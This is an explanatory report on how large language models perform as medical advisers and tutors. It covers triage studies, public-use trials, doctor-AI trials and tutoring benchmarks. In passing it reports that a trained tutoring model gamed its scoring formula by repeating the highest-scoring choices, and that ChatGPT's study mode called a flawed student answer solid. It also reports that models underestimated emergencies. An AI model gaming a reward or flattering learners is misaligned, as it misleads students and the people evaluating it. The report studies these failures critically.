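A model that answers an exam question by reasoning should still get it right when the options change but the medicine doesn't. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six models in March and April 2025. The researchers took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions, and the test used the 68 for which the new option was correct.

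| Model | Original questions | Right answer replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering, lost the fewest points. The altered questions are harder, so even a model that truly reasoned might have lost some points, though Bedi and colleagues argue it would have lost none. A test-taker can pick "iron deficiency" by recognising one good match, but has to rule out every other option before choosing "none of the other answers". No doctors or students sat the altered test, so nobody knows how many points they would have lost. Still, all six models faced the same change, and GPT-4o lost 37 points while DeepSeek-R1 lost nine, so GPT-4o probably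 owed much of its original score to recognising familiar answers.

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on medical journal quizzes that pair a short case with an image, such as a scan or a skin photograph. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from *JAMA*. The *JAMA* score is therefore weak evidence that a model can read an image.

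Clinicians then picked out 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that nobody should be able to answer without the picture. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the picture and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the picture because it usually refused to answer, as a patient would want a doctor to do without seeing the scan.

GPT-5 seems to have found clues in the answer options. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score without the picture dropped to 20%, no better than chance. With the picture, its score rose to 90.9%, as expected of a model that can see the image and rule out absurd answers. Shuffling the options lowered its score by almost six points without the picture but did not lower it with the picture.

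In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and swapped each picture for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They conclude that models rely on learned associations between pictures and answers, though they acknowledge that the new pictures may also have been harder to interpret. But a model that ignored the pictures would have kept its old answers and scored at most 16.7%, so GPT-5 was using the pictures, though much less reliably than its original score suggested.

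*Nature Medicine* published these stress tests in June 2026. *We stress tested many frontier AI models for multimodal medical reasoning* (Topol, 2026) names three models, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which the labs had replaced by then. Newer evidence supports one part of the argument. For *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), physicians changed details of written cases in ways that should not affect the advice. In tests that ran into June 2026, every model did worse on the changed cases.

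### Deciding how urgent a problem is

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that, among other things, advises people how soon to see a clinician, a decision doctors call triage. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 30 invented cases in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Each case had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood tests. The researchers also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family played the symptoms down, which gave 960 answers. Each time, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

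In cases with one correct level, ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends. It chose the right level in 93.0% of answers on semi-urgent cases and 76.9% on urgent ones, but in only 35.2% on cases that needed no doctor and 48.4% on emergencies. Its errors on minor complaints told people to see a doctor when they could have stayed at home, which would waste time and money. Its errors on emergencies were more serious, because in 33 of 64 answers (51.6%) it told someone who needed a hospital immediately to see a doctor in the next day or two.

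Those 64 answers come from only four case descriptions, covering asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 answers on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health never underestimated the urgency. The weakness that Ramaswamy and colleagues found therefore concerns emergencies that are still developing, and the study doesn't show how often the tool misses emergencies in general.

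In borderline cases, reassuring remarks from relatives affected ChatGPT Health's advice less than the study's headline odds ratio of 11.7 implies. The remarks made it four times as likely to change its advice (13.3% of answers, up from 3.3%), but only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Nearly all the advice given after a reassuring remark stayed within what the physicians considered acceptable.

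The form of the question also affected the results. Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health to answer with a letter and not to ask for more information. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the same 60 case descriptions to six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in their region. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer:

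| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable level, all 60 descriptions | Urgency too low, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| As a patient might write it | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Between the first row and the third, the overall score hardly changed, but the error rate on emergencies tripled. In the third row, two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, assigned each free-text answer to one of the four levels, and they put every answer that counted as an error at "within 24 to 48 hours". Those answers usually advised faster care than that. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high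 or there was no way to check. None of the four levels fits such advice. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose the emergency department every time.

An earlier experiment by the same team found the opposite effect. On a different asthma case, which language models had written under a physician's direction, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 25 of 25 free-text answers but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a lettered option. A single triage percentage therefore means little unless the tester also reports how much it changes with the answer format.

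But when the original asthma case gave only symptoms, the six models recommended the emergency department in at most a third of runs, whatever the format. A better model can't settle whether that was a mistake, because doctors disagree about the standard. The three physicians behind the original test considered the emergency department the only right answer. The physician who audited the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed, because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

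Fraile Navarro and colleagues also did not retest what may be the most worrying result in the original study. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line. An invented 27-year-old patient wrote of having thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also mentioned normal blood test results. Ten of the 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts never triggered the banner. The answer format was the same throughout, so it can't explain why the banner appeared only sometimes. OpenAI may have fixed the fault since, but a buyer would need a new test to know.

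Newer models still underestimate the urgency of some serious cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares 150 answers from each of three models to patients' questions about breathing problems. Each model gave 50 answers on high-risk cases. ChatGPT-5.5 set the urgency too low in four of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in 11. ChatGPT-5.5's error rate was 8%, but with so few answers its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. The 8% is lower than the rate Ramaswamy and colleagues found, but the two studies used different cases, so the difference doesn't prove that models have improved.

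### Members of the public with a chatbot

These triage tests all score a single reply, while a real patient can answer questions and come back with more details. Fraile Navarro and colleagues expect this back-and-forth to help the model. But Ramaswamy and colleagues expect real use to go worse than their test, because people leave out symptoms and misapply advice. Stanford Medicine (2026) describes research in which models did worse when they had to ask follow-up questions and work with incomplete information.

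The best evidence on what happens with real people comes from an Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and gave each of them up to two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to decide what care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the last group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

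The models knew which conditions to consider, but the right one got lost in several steps:

1. When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time.
2. Participants passed on less than the full text. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message contained only part of the necessary information. In nine of those 16, the participant never mentioned any further symptoms.
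3. During the conversations, the models named a relevant condition 65.7% of the time (GPT-4o) to 73.2% (Command R+).
4. The relevant condition came mixed with others. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were correct.
5. Participants then had to choose. They listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Fewer than 34.5% of their answers included a relevant condition.

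Performance fell by roughly 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 30 between the conversation and the participant's answer. A model that asked better questions could recover some of the first loss, but to reduce the second, it would also have to make clear which of its suggestions mattered most.

People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that chatbot users had. If a third of the chatbot users named one, for example, about 47% of the comparison group would have. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care, and most people in both chose wrongly. The models' own errors were part of the problem, because even with the full scenario they chose the right level only 56.3% of the time.

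Small changes in wording could also make a very big difference to the advice, Bean told The New York Times in *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Two participants described the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, in very similar terms. GPT-4o told one of them to rest in a dark, quiet room. The other wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, with a stiff neck, and GPT-4o replied that this was an emergency.

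Benchmark scores did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues picked 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases, a model correctly answered more than 80% of the questions matched to a scenario, but people using that model on the scenario succeeded less than 20% of the time.

Simulated patients were also a poor substitute for real people. When another model played the participant, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Its success at naming relevant conditions in each scenario showed no relationship to people's success in the same scenario. This weakens any safety test that relies on a simulated user, including Anthropic's tests of long conversations about self-harm, although the Oxford simulation used GPT-4o with a short prompt, and Anthropic's scripts come from policy experts.

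### Doctors with a model

Doctors gained little from having a language model in early studies, though they should be better than the public at judging its suggestions. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with physicians. Bean and colleagues, looking back on research from this period, write that physicians with a language model did only marginally better on diagnostic problems than physicians without one, and that both did worse than the model alone.

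Wu and colleagues have since run a trial with a much newer model, GPT-5.4. Its cases come from NOHARM, a benchmark they built from real messages in which a doctor asked a specialist for advice. The 100 cases span ten specialties. For each case, specialists rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, by how much good or harm it would do. Both recommending a harmful action and leaving out a necessary one count as errors.

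The main score, called F1, combines two shares. Precision is the share of recommended actions that are appropriate, and recall is the share of the necessary actions that the plan includes:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a case calls for ten actions and a doctor lists six, of which five are appropriate. Precision is 5/6, recall is 5/10 and F1 is 0.63. A model lists 12, of which nine are appropriate, so precision is 9/12, recall is 9/10 and F1 is 0.82. The model scores higher even though it makes three inappropriate recommendations and the doctor makes one. Wu and colleagues also give more weight to errors that could do more damage, so a single dangerous recommendation can lower a plan's score more than this simple example suggests.

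In the trial, 101 American physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. They scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but the gain was modest, partly because some doctors ignored the tool. The gap was larger between those who used AI and those who did not. Because the doctors decided for themselves whether to use it, that larger gap may partly reflect which doctors used AI or which cases they used it on.

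Even with help, the doctors scored below the leading models working alone. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with the model per case and often left out useful actions it had suggested. Wu and colleagues calculate that plans combining the doctor's and the model's ideas would have beaten both the doctor and the model. The Oxford participants also failed to carry good advice into their final answers, but the problem was milder among the doctors.

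Some of the models' lead may come from thoroughness, since a busy doctor may not write down a step that seems obvious, and the score would count it as missing. The doctors and models got the same kind of instruction about how to answer, which makes the comparison fairer. But nobody carried out the plans, so the trial shows that GPT-5.4 helps doctors write better plans but doesn't show whether their patients do better.

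### Harm from advice that leaves something out

NOHARM also estimates how often a model's advice could cause serious harm if a doctor followed it exactly. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% for the best system to 24.6% for the worst. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was safer than doing nothing, but the differences between systems are large enough to matter to a doctor choosing one.

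More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the advice left out a test, treatment or follow-up that the patient needed. An omission is harder to catch than a bad recommendation because a doctor reviewing the answer has to notice what is missing. Safety tests that check for forbidden content would miss these errors.

OpenAI deducts points for long answers on HealthBench, but in NOHARM, general-purpose models did better when the prompt encouraged them to be complete. A lab that trained its model to write shorter replies might raise its length-adjusted HealthBench score but leave out the one sentence about a repeat X-ray.

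"Potential for severe harm" is a judgment about written advice, not a count of injured patients. A doctor might notice the missing test, or a pharmacist might stop the wrong drug. In the NOHARM trial, doctors who used GPT-5.4 sometimes added appropriate actions that the model had missed, but they also left out many of its good suggestions, so human review can introduce errors as well as remove them.

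### Patients in a clinic

Google's study of AMIE in Boston is closer to ordinary care, since the patients had real complaints and real appointments. Brodeur and colleagues designed the system to avoid the first loss in the Oxford trial. AMIE keeps a list of missing information, chooses its questions accordingly and summarises the patient's story so the patient can correct it before AMIE suggests any diagnosis. Its suggestions go to both the patient and a doctor, so the patient does not have to decide alone which to believe.

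The study shows that this arrangement can work, at least with close supervision. After each chat, the supervising physician stayed on the video call to answer the patient's questions and correct any mistakes AMIE made. A clinic that used AMIE to save doctors' time could not have a doctor watch every conversation. The doctors who saw the patients said that AMIE's summary helped them prepare, but the study had no group of patients without AMIE, so it can't show whether visits were shorter, diagnoses came sooner or patients recovered faster.

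One hundred patients are also too few to rule out uncommon dangers. The supervisors never had to stop a chat, but even if 3% of such chats needed stopping, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 (0.97 to the power of 100). A health service with a million such chats a year would want to know whether the risk is 3% or 0.003%, and only a much larger study could distinguish them. For the same reason, finding no significant difference between AMIE's diagnoses and the doctors' does not prove that the two are equally good.

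### Newer models and better products

AI labs can fairly object that many of these studies tested old models. The Oxford participants used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has replaced several times since. OpenAI says in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care, asking for relevant context and explaining uncertainty. The Oxford conversations lacked these skills. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to the same announcement, so even a small improvement would reach many people.

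The objection is strongest for knowledge and reasoning. Models that reason at length lost fewer points when Bedi and colleagues changed the questions, and newer models did better under the stricter conditions Gu and colleagues used. Doctors gained more from GPT-5.4 than earlier research suggested they would, though the tasks also differed.

The medical claims are much weaker for use by the public. In OpenAI's comparison with physicians, doctors judged written replies, and HealthBench scores the next message in a conversation. Neither measures whether the person who asked then goes to the right place for care. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether the people using them will do better. In their trial, the models already named a relevant condition almost every time when given the full scenario, so more knowledge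 of diseases could not have helped much. The models had more room to improve at choosing the right level of care. Asking better questions and giving clearer advice might also have helped, but the labs have not yet shown that newer models bring these gains to ordinary users.

Evidence conflicts on whether specialised clinical products are safer than general chatbots. In NOHARM, the clinical tools made fewer severe errors than the leading general-purpose models. But EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports a study in *Nature Medicine* in which general-purpose models did better on three other tests. On open-ended medical conversations, GPT scored 88.0%, while the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate scored 62.6% and 61.3%. Looking up sources may help a tool include every step of a treatment plan without making it better at talking to patients.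 A hospital should therefore look for a test close to the work it has in mind rather than rely on the word "clinical" in a product's name.

The labs' claims about their models' medical knowledge are sound, and the claim that the models can reason through a written case holds with some reservations. The leading models now outscore general physicians on realistic consultation cases, although irrelevant details affect their answers and they leave things out. Claims about reading medical images need more caution, because models can pass some of the tests without using the images. There is still no good evidence that members of the public make safer decisions with a general-purpose chatbot than with a search engine, or that a chatbot can triage emergencies reliably without a clinician.

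Labs could test the first of these before a launch. The Oxford team collected its data in under eight weeks and paid participants £2.25 each, or about £3,000 in total. Writing the scenarios and paying doctors to check them would add to the cost, but a lab could reuse the scenarios to compare several generations of its models.

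## How teaching ability is tested

Teaching is harder to test than medical advice. A doctor can often tell by reading a reply to a patient whether it is sound, but a correct reply to a pupil can still be a bad lesson if it does the pupil's thinking for them. The result of a lesson is also what the pupil learns, which may take weeks to show.

Suppose a pupil writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, having added the tops and then the bottoms. A test built around this mistake could measure four different things:

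1. Knowledge of the subject. Can the model add the two fractions correctly? Any mathematics benchmark with an answer key measures this.
2. Knowledge of teaching methods. Can the model pick, from four options, the activity most likely to reveal what the pupil has misunderstood? Exams for teachers contain questions like this.
3. The quality of a tutoring reply. What does the model write back to this pupil? An expert or a model grader has to judge the answer.
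4. Learning by the student. Can the pupil add 1/4 and 1/5 without help next week? Researchers can find out only by working with pupils, as Google and the tutoring company Eedi did in a randomised trial in UK classrooms, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025).

### Exam questions for teachers

Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, built the Pedagogy Benchmark from exams that help decide how Chilean teachers advance in their careers. They translated 9,978 multiple-choice questions from 192 exam papers into English and removed duplicates. A teaching expert discarded questions that were unclear or specific to Chile. The finished benchmark has 920 general questions and 223 on special educational needs.

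One question is which preschool child has learned to communicate the properties of natural objects. The right answer is a girl who rubs some seeds in her hands and says "Prickly". A girl who collects different leaves in a basket is a wrong answer because she hasn't said anything about them.

In June 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of 97 models on the general questions, with 88.8%. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were less than two points behind. Lelièvre and colleagues estimate that teachers would average about 50%, but the models' lead is less certain than it looks. The estimate is based on average marks for whole exam papers, because nobody has published teachers' results on the individual questions. The team also removed about 10% of the questions after most models got them wrong. Many of these had real flaws, but removing them also raised the models' scores. The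 questions and answers are public, so newer models may have been trained on them.

### Marking a tutor's reply

*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Scale AI, tests what a model writes to a student. It has 1,490 exchanges in six high-school science, mathematics and computing subjects, and 828 of them include an image, such as a photo of handwritten work. In each one, the model has to explain an idea again after a follow-up question, assess a wrong solution, or give a hint to a student who is stuck.

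Subject experts wrote a separate rubric of 3 to 39 criteria for each exchange. A response earns 5 points for meeting an important criterion and 1 point for a minor one, and loses 5 points for some serious faults. The score is calculated the same way as on HealthBench.

Suppose the pupil who wrote 2/5 has asked for a hint. Here are two possible replies:

> (A) You added the tops and the bottoms, but halves and thirds are pieces of different sizes. Use a common denominator: 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6.

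> (B) I see you added the tops together and the bottoms together. Before you change anything, is 2/5 bigger or smaller than the 1/2 you started with? What does that tell you?

An invented rubric in the style of TutorBench might mark them like this:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the pupil's mistake | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves the next step to the pupil | +5 | No | Yes |
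| Mentions a common denominator | +1 | Yes | No |
| Reveals the answer | −5 | Yes | No |

Reply A earns 5 + 1 − 5 = 1 of 11 possible points (9%), and Reply B earns 10 (91%). A program that checked for the answer 5/6 would have passed A and failed B. But if the pupil had asked for a full correction, a good rubric would probably have given points for the complete working in A.

Other rubrics grade the amount of help more finely. *REAT* (2026), a paper on mathematics tutoring, uses a scale from 0 to 4 for scaffolding, meaning support that leaves the thinking to the student. A tutor that gives the answer outright scores 0, and one that asks a question and then immediately answers it scores 2.

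On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *TutorBench*, Meta's Muse Spark leads with 68.6%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 56.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 55.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 53.7%. The list doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or any of the Fable models. Apart from Muse Spark, progress has been slow. GPT-5.4 Pro scored only 1.3 points more than GPT-5, which came out seven months earlier, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

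The scores are low partly because Srinivasa and colleagues tried each exchange on five leading models and kept it only if at least three of them scored below 50%. A score of 55% therefore doesn't mean that a model fails nearly half of what an ordinary tutoring session requires. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with human experts slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another (0.78 against 0.75).

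TutorBench also scores only one reply, which makes it a poor fit for a tutor that works through conversation. ChatGPT's study mode, which is meant to guide students instead of giving them answers, scored 46.9%, compared with 55.3% for GPT-5 without it. Study mode often explained part of a problem and then asked the student a question before it had covered everything in the rubric. Its complete replies also missed more criteria, so the partial explanations don't account for the whole gap. In one case, it told a student that a flawed answer was solid.

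### Solving problems and teaching them

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) compares how well the same models solve mathematics problems and tutor pupils. Two of its seven tasks test mathematics. Three test whether the model can tell that a pupil's solution is wrong, find the first mistake and correct it. In the other two, the model writes the next reply in a tutoring conversation, once with a simple instruction and once with a detailed one.

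To mark the replies, the researchers trained a small model to recognise the difference between more and less effective teaching. The score is how often this grader prefers the model's reply to the one a human teacher wrote. These are some of the results with the simple instruction:

| Model | Problems solved | Preferred to the teacher's reply | Preferred in longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
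| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 94% | 64% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 63% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 50% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 88% | 6% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 64% | 45% |

Macina and colleagues' results show that a high score for solving problems is a poor guide to tutoring. The results less clearly support their conclusion that there is a trade-off between expertise and teaching. Qwen2.5-Math, a model built for mathematics, fits that conclusion well, but LearnLM, which Google trained for teaching, was the best at solving problems and tied for the best replies.

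GPT-4o reached the right answer in 84% of cases where a pupil had gone wrong, but it scored only 0.37 out of 1 at finding the pupil's first mistake. A tutor who can't find the mistake will struggle to give a useful hint. When the prompt told GPT-4o to nudge pupils, ask guiding questions and avoid overwhelming them, the grader preferred its replies to the teachers' 82% of the time, up from 50%. All the models in the table are now old, and newer ones may need less prompting.

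### Knowing when to help

A rubric that always rewards withholding the answer can also be wrong. Reply B would suit a pupil who understands what 2/5 means, but one who doesn't would need more help. *TutorMoments* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, tests how well models judge how much help to give. It uses 462 transcripts of real mathematics tutoring with American pupils in grades 2 to 7. Experienced teachers marked more than 1,500 moments when the tutor had to choose between making a problem easier and asking the pupil to think harder. The model takes over at one of these moments and tutors a simulated pupil for five turns.

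Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, tended to help too much when the prompt only asked for good tutoring. Explaining the trade-off in the prompt raised every model's scores, though even the best had plenty of room to improve. With that prompt, the models also scored higher than the human tutors in the transcripts, who pushed for harder thinking in only 18% of the moments that called for it. This comparison is unfair to the human tutors, because the teachers had looked for moments when the tutoring could have gone better. The pupil is also played by another language model, and in the Oxford medical study simulated patients were a poor substitute for real people.

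Researchers have published many other tests of tutoring in 2026, most of them in mathematics or computing. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) introduces KMP-Bench, which scores replies in school mathematics against six teaching principles and tests the underlying skills separately. In *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation*, Al Hannan, Garcia and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to grade replies on whether they recognise a mistake, locate it, offer guidance and give the student something to do next. This grader gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 82.9%, ChatGPT 5.5 Instant 80.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 74.0%.

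*Evaluating and Improving Pedagogical Fit in LLM-Based AI Tutors* (Barlog, Craig and Peng, 2026) compares four AI tutors on an index of how well a reply suits the learner's readiness and place in the curriculum. The differences were modest, with scores from 0.557 to 0.638. Barlog and colleagues then used the index to find 62 weak replies and had the models rewrite them. Human reviewers judged many of the new versions better.

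A few tests go beyond a single mathematics lesson. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) draws its marking criteria from case studies of students with challenging behaviour, including what has worked or backfired with each student. L2-Bench, from Oxford University Press, covers language teaching. In *Which LLM do you think is best for language learning?*, Knight and Edgell (2026) answer "it depends". According to Edtech Insiders' *New Tutoring Benchmarks Continue to Reveal Gaps in AI Models*, EduClaw-Bench follows simulated learners for 30 days. To tutor well throughout, a system must remember a learner's progress and space out practice. Almost none of the systems tested, which included some based on GPT-5.5, managed this.

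Teachers also spend much of their time marking. Vals AI's *SAGE* gives models handwritten undergraduate work in mathematics and computer science, with a list of possible deductions, and compares their marks with an answer key. The score is the average of the percentage of real errors that the model caught and the percentage of correct items that it left alone, so a model that never deducted anything would score 50%.

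Claude Opus 5.5 led on November 19 with 91.3%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 90.5%. All of the top ten were too lenient, missing real errors more often than they took points off correct work. When Vals AI added a sentence telling five models not to give students the benefit of the doubt, scores changed by up to 4.5 points and a different model came first. A school's instructions could therefore matter more than which of the leading models it chooses.

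### Higher scores and worse lessons

Training a model to score well on a teaching test can make it teach worse. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) had models plan five activities for a student and make five choices about each activity, such as how much support to give. A formula scored each choice from −1 to +1 for how well it suited the student, and the scores were averaged.

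Researchers trained an open model on better choices for the cases with the lowest scores. The average score for these cases rose from +0.05 to +0.42, but the average rating in blind reviews by 31 trained educators fell from 4.46 to 3.03. The model had learned to repeat the highest-scoring choices in all five activities.

Suppose close guidance scores +0.8 for a beginner and lighter coaching scores +0.4. A plan with close guidance in all five activities averages +0.8, while one that switches to coaching for the last two averages +0.64. The second plan may still be better, because the student should need less help by then, but the formula treats the student as a beginner throughout. Any lab that turned a tutoring rubric into a training reward would have to guard against shortcuts such as giving close guidance in every activity.

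Graders may also apply the wrong standard of good teaching. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) had 16 models rate the teaching in transcripts of mathematics lessons from American fourth- and fifth-grade classrooms. It compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with the teachers' "value added", an estimate of how much more their pupils improved over a year than pupils with similar earlier results.

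The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with the observers' ratings. Models that agreed more with the observers did not match pupils' learning gains any better, and often gave higher ratings to teachers whose pupils learned less. Combining several models, with more weight for those that did well on pedagogy benchmarks, often made the ratings worse.

The models had only part of each transcript, while the observers watched videos, and value added is a noisy measure. The study also concerns human teachers, so it doesn't show that graders misjudge AI tutors in the same way. But it weakens the case for relying on TutorBench's grader. The grader's ratings tend to agree with those of experts, but that agreement doesn't show whether a reply helps anyone learn.

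### Google's comparisons by educators

Google has published the most detailed teaching tests of the three labs. *LearnLM* (2024) calls ideal tutoring "prohibitively difficult to define" because it varies with subject, age group and culture. Google's LearnLM team therefore trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to follow whatever teaching instructions a school or developer gave it, such as not revealing the answer.

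To test LearnLM, people with tutoring experience played students in 49 scenarios, each talking to two models without knowing which was which. Other experts then compared the conversations. They preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by 31%, to the original Gemini 1.5 Pro by 13% and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11%. These percentages measure the average strength of preference on a seven-point scale, not how often LearnLM won. Although the experts preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o as a tutor, it scored 77.3% on the Pedagogy Benchmark's exam questions about teaching, one point less than GPT-4o.

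Google added teaching examples to the training of its main Gemini models and ran a larger comparison, *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025). In it, 189 educators produced 1,333 pairs of conversations, and 206 experts reviewed them. Excluding ties, the experts thought Gemini 2.5 Pro was the better tutor in 81.8% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, 74.2% with o3, 71.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 61.0% with ChatGPT-4o, the version of GPT-4o tuned for chat.

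Gemini also came first on each of Google's five teaching principles. Google's *Evidence-Based Exemplar* (2025) lists these as encouraging active learning, managing how much a student has to take in at once, helping students reflect on their own thinking, stimulating curiosity and adapting to the learner.

The educators who played the students saw less difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o, rating them equally good at helping them reach their learning goals. One remarked that a lazy student would have loved ChatGPT-4o's help but a tutor would not. A test that asks students which chatbot they like could therefore reward the wrong behaviour.

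Google designed the scenarios, partly with ideas from its Gemini product team, and had trained its model for the kind of teaching they tested. Blind reviews by outside experts reduce the risk of bias but can't remove that advantage. Gemini's lead was smaller on narrower tasks. It tied with ChatGPT-4o at 84.1% when marking 2,000 written answers from students in Ghana. On a Khan Academy test, it missed about a fifth of students' wrong answers, slightly more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

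Both sets of results appeared in separate research papers, but Google has also used them to promote its general-purpose model. Google's *Learn in newer, deeper ways with Gemini* cites the 2025 comparison and calls Gemini 2.5 "the world's leading model for learning", and a Google Cloud product page also uses the results. The research paper said that the Gemini 2.5 technical report would give more detail on these teaching capabilities. Google has tied teaching more closely to a general-purpose release than OpenAI or Anthropic has, though all three companies have since replaced the models in the comparison.

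### OpenAI's suite and Anthropic's usage reports

OpenAI launched study mode in July 2025 as a set of instructions for ChatGPT, written with teachers and other experts. The company said in *Introducing study mode* that it planned to train this behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked. Tutoring would then be part of the general-purpose model, and OpenAI would have a good reason to test it before each launch.

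So far, OpenAI has focused on measuring students instead. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* describes the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which the company developed with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford University. The suite is meant to track learners' progress over time, including their reasoning and critical thinking, whereas most studies rely on a final exam. OpenAI also wants to use the results to improve its models.

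Axios reported in March that OpenAI planned more validation studies before releasing the suite to schools and universities (*OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact*, 2026). OpenAI says on a page about its education programmes that the suite "will soon be available". The company has since started a research programme called the Learning Lab and expects that some of its questions could take years to answer (*OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education*).

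A commentator in Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is suspicious of a company that invents a new measure to show that its product works. University partners offer some protection, but outsiders will need the full suite to check it properly. The suite follows students over time and doesn't score each new model, so it can't replace a capability test at launch. OpenAI describes this work on its education pages, but the benchmark table for GPT-6 Astra has no row for teaching.

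Anthropic offers Claude for Education, a version for universities with a learning mode that guides students through questions. It also publishes reports on how people use Claude, including a 2025 report on university students that Srinivasa and colleagues cite as evidence of how widely students have adopted these tools. Neither the product nor the reports test Claude's teaching ability. A usage report can show that students ask for help with calculus, but not whether Claude's explanations are good.

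Anthropic's June and September system cards don't include tests of teaching either, so the best evidence on Claude as a tutor comes from outside the company. On TutorBench in 2025, Claude models were better than competing models at giving hints but worse at re-explaining ideas and assessing students' work.

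## What trials with students show

A student who practises with a chatbot can get more problems right and then do worse on the exam. Trials of AI in education therefore have to measure how students do both with the tool and later without it. Tutoring benchmarks measure neither, because they score only the model's replies.

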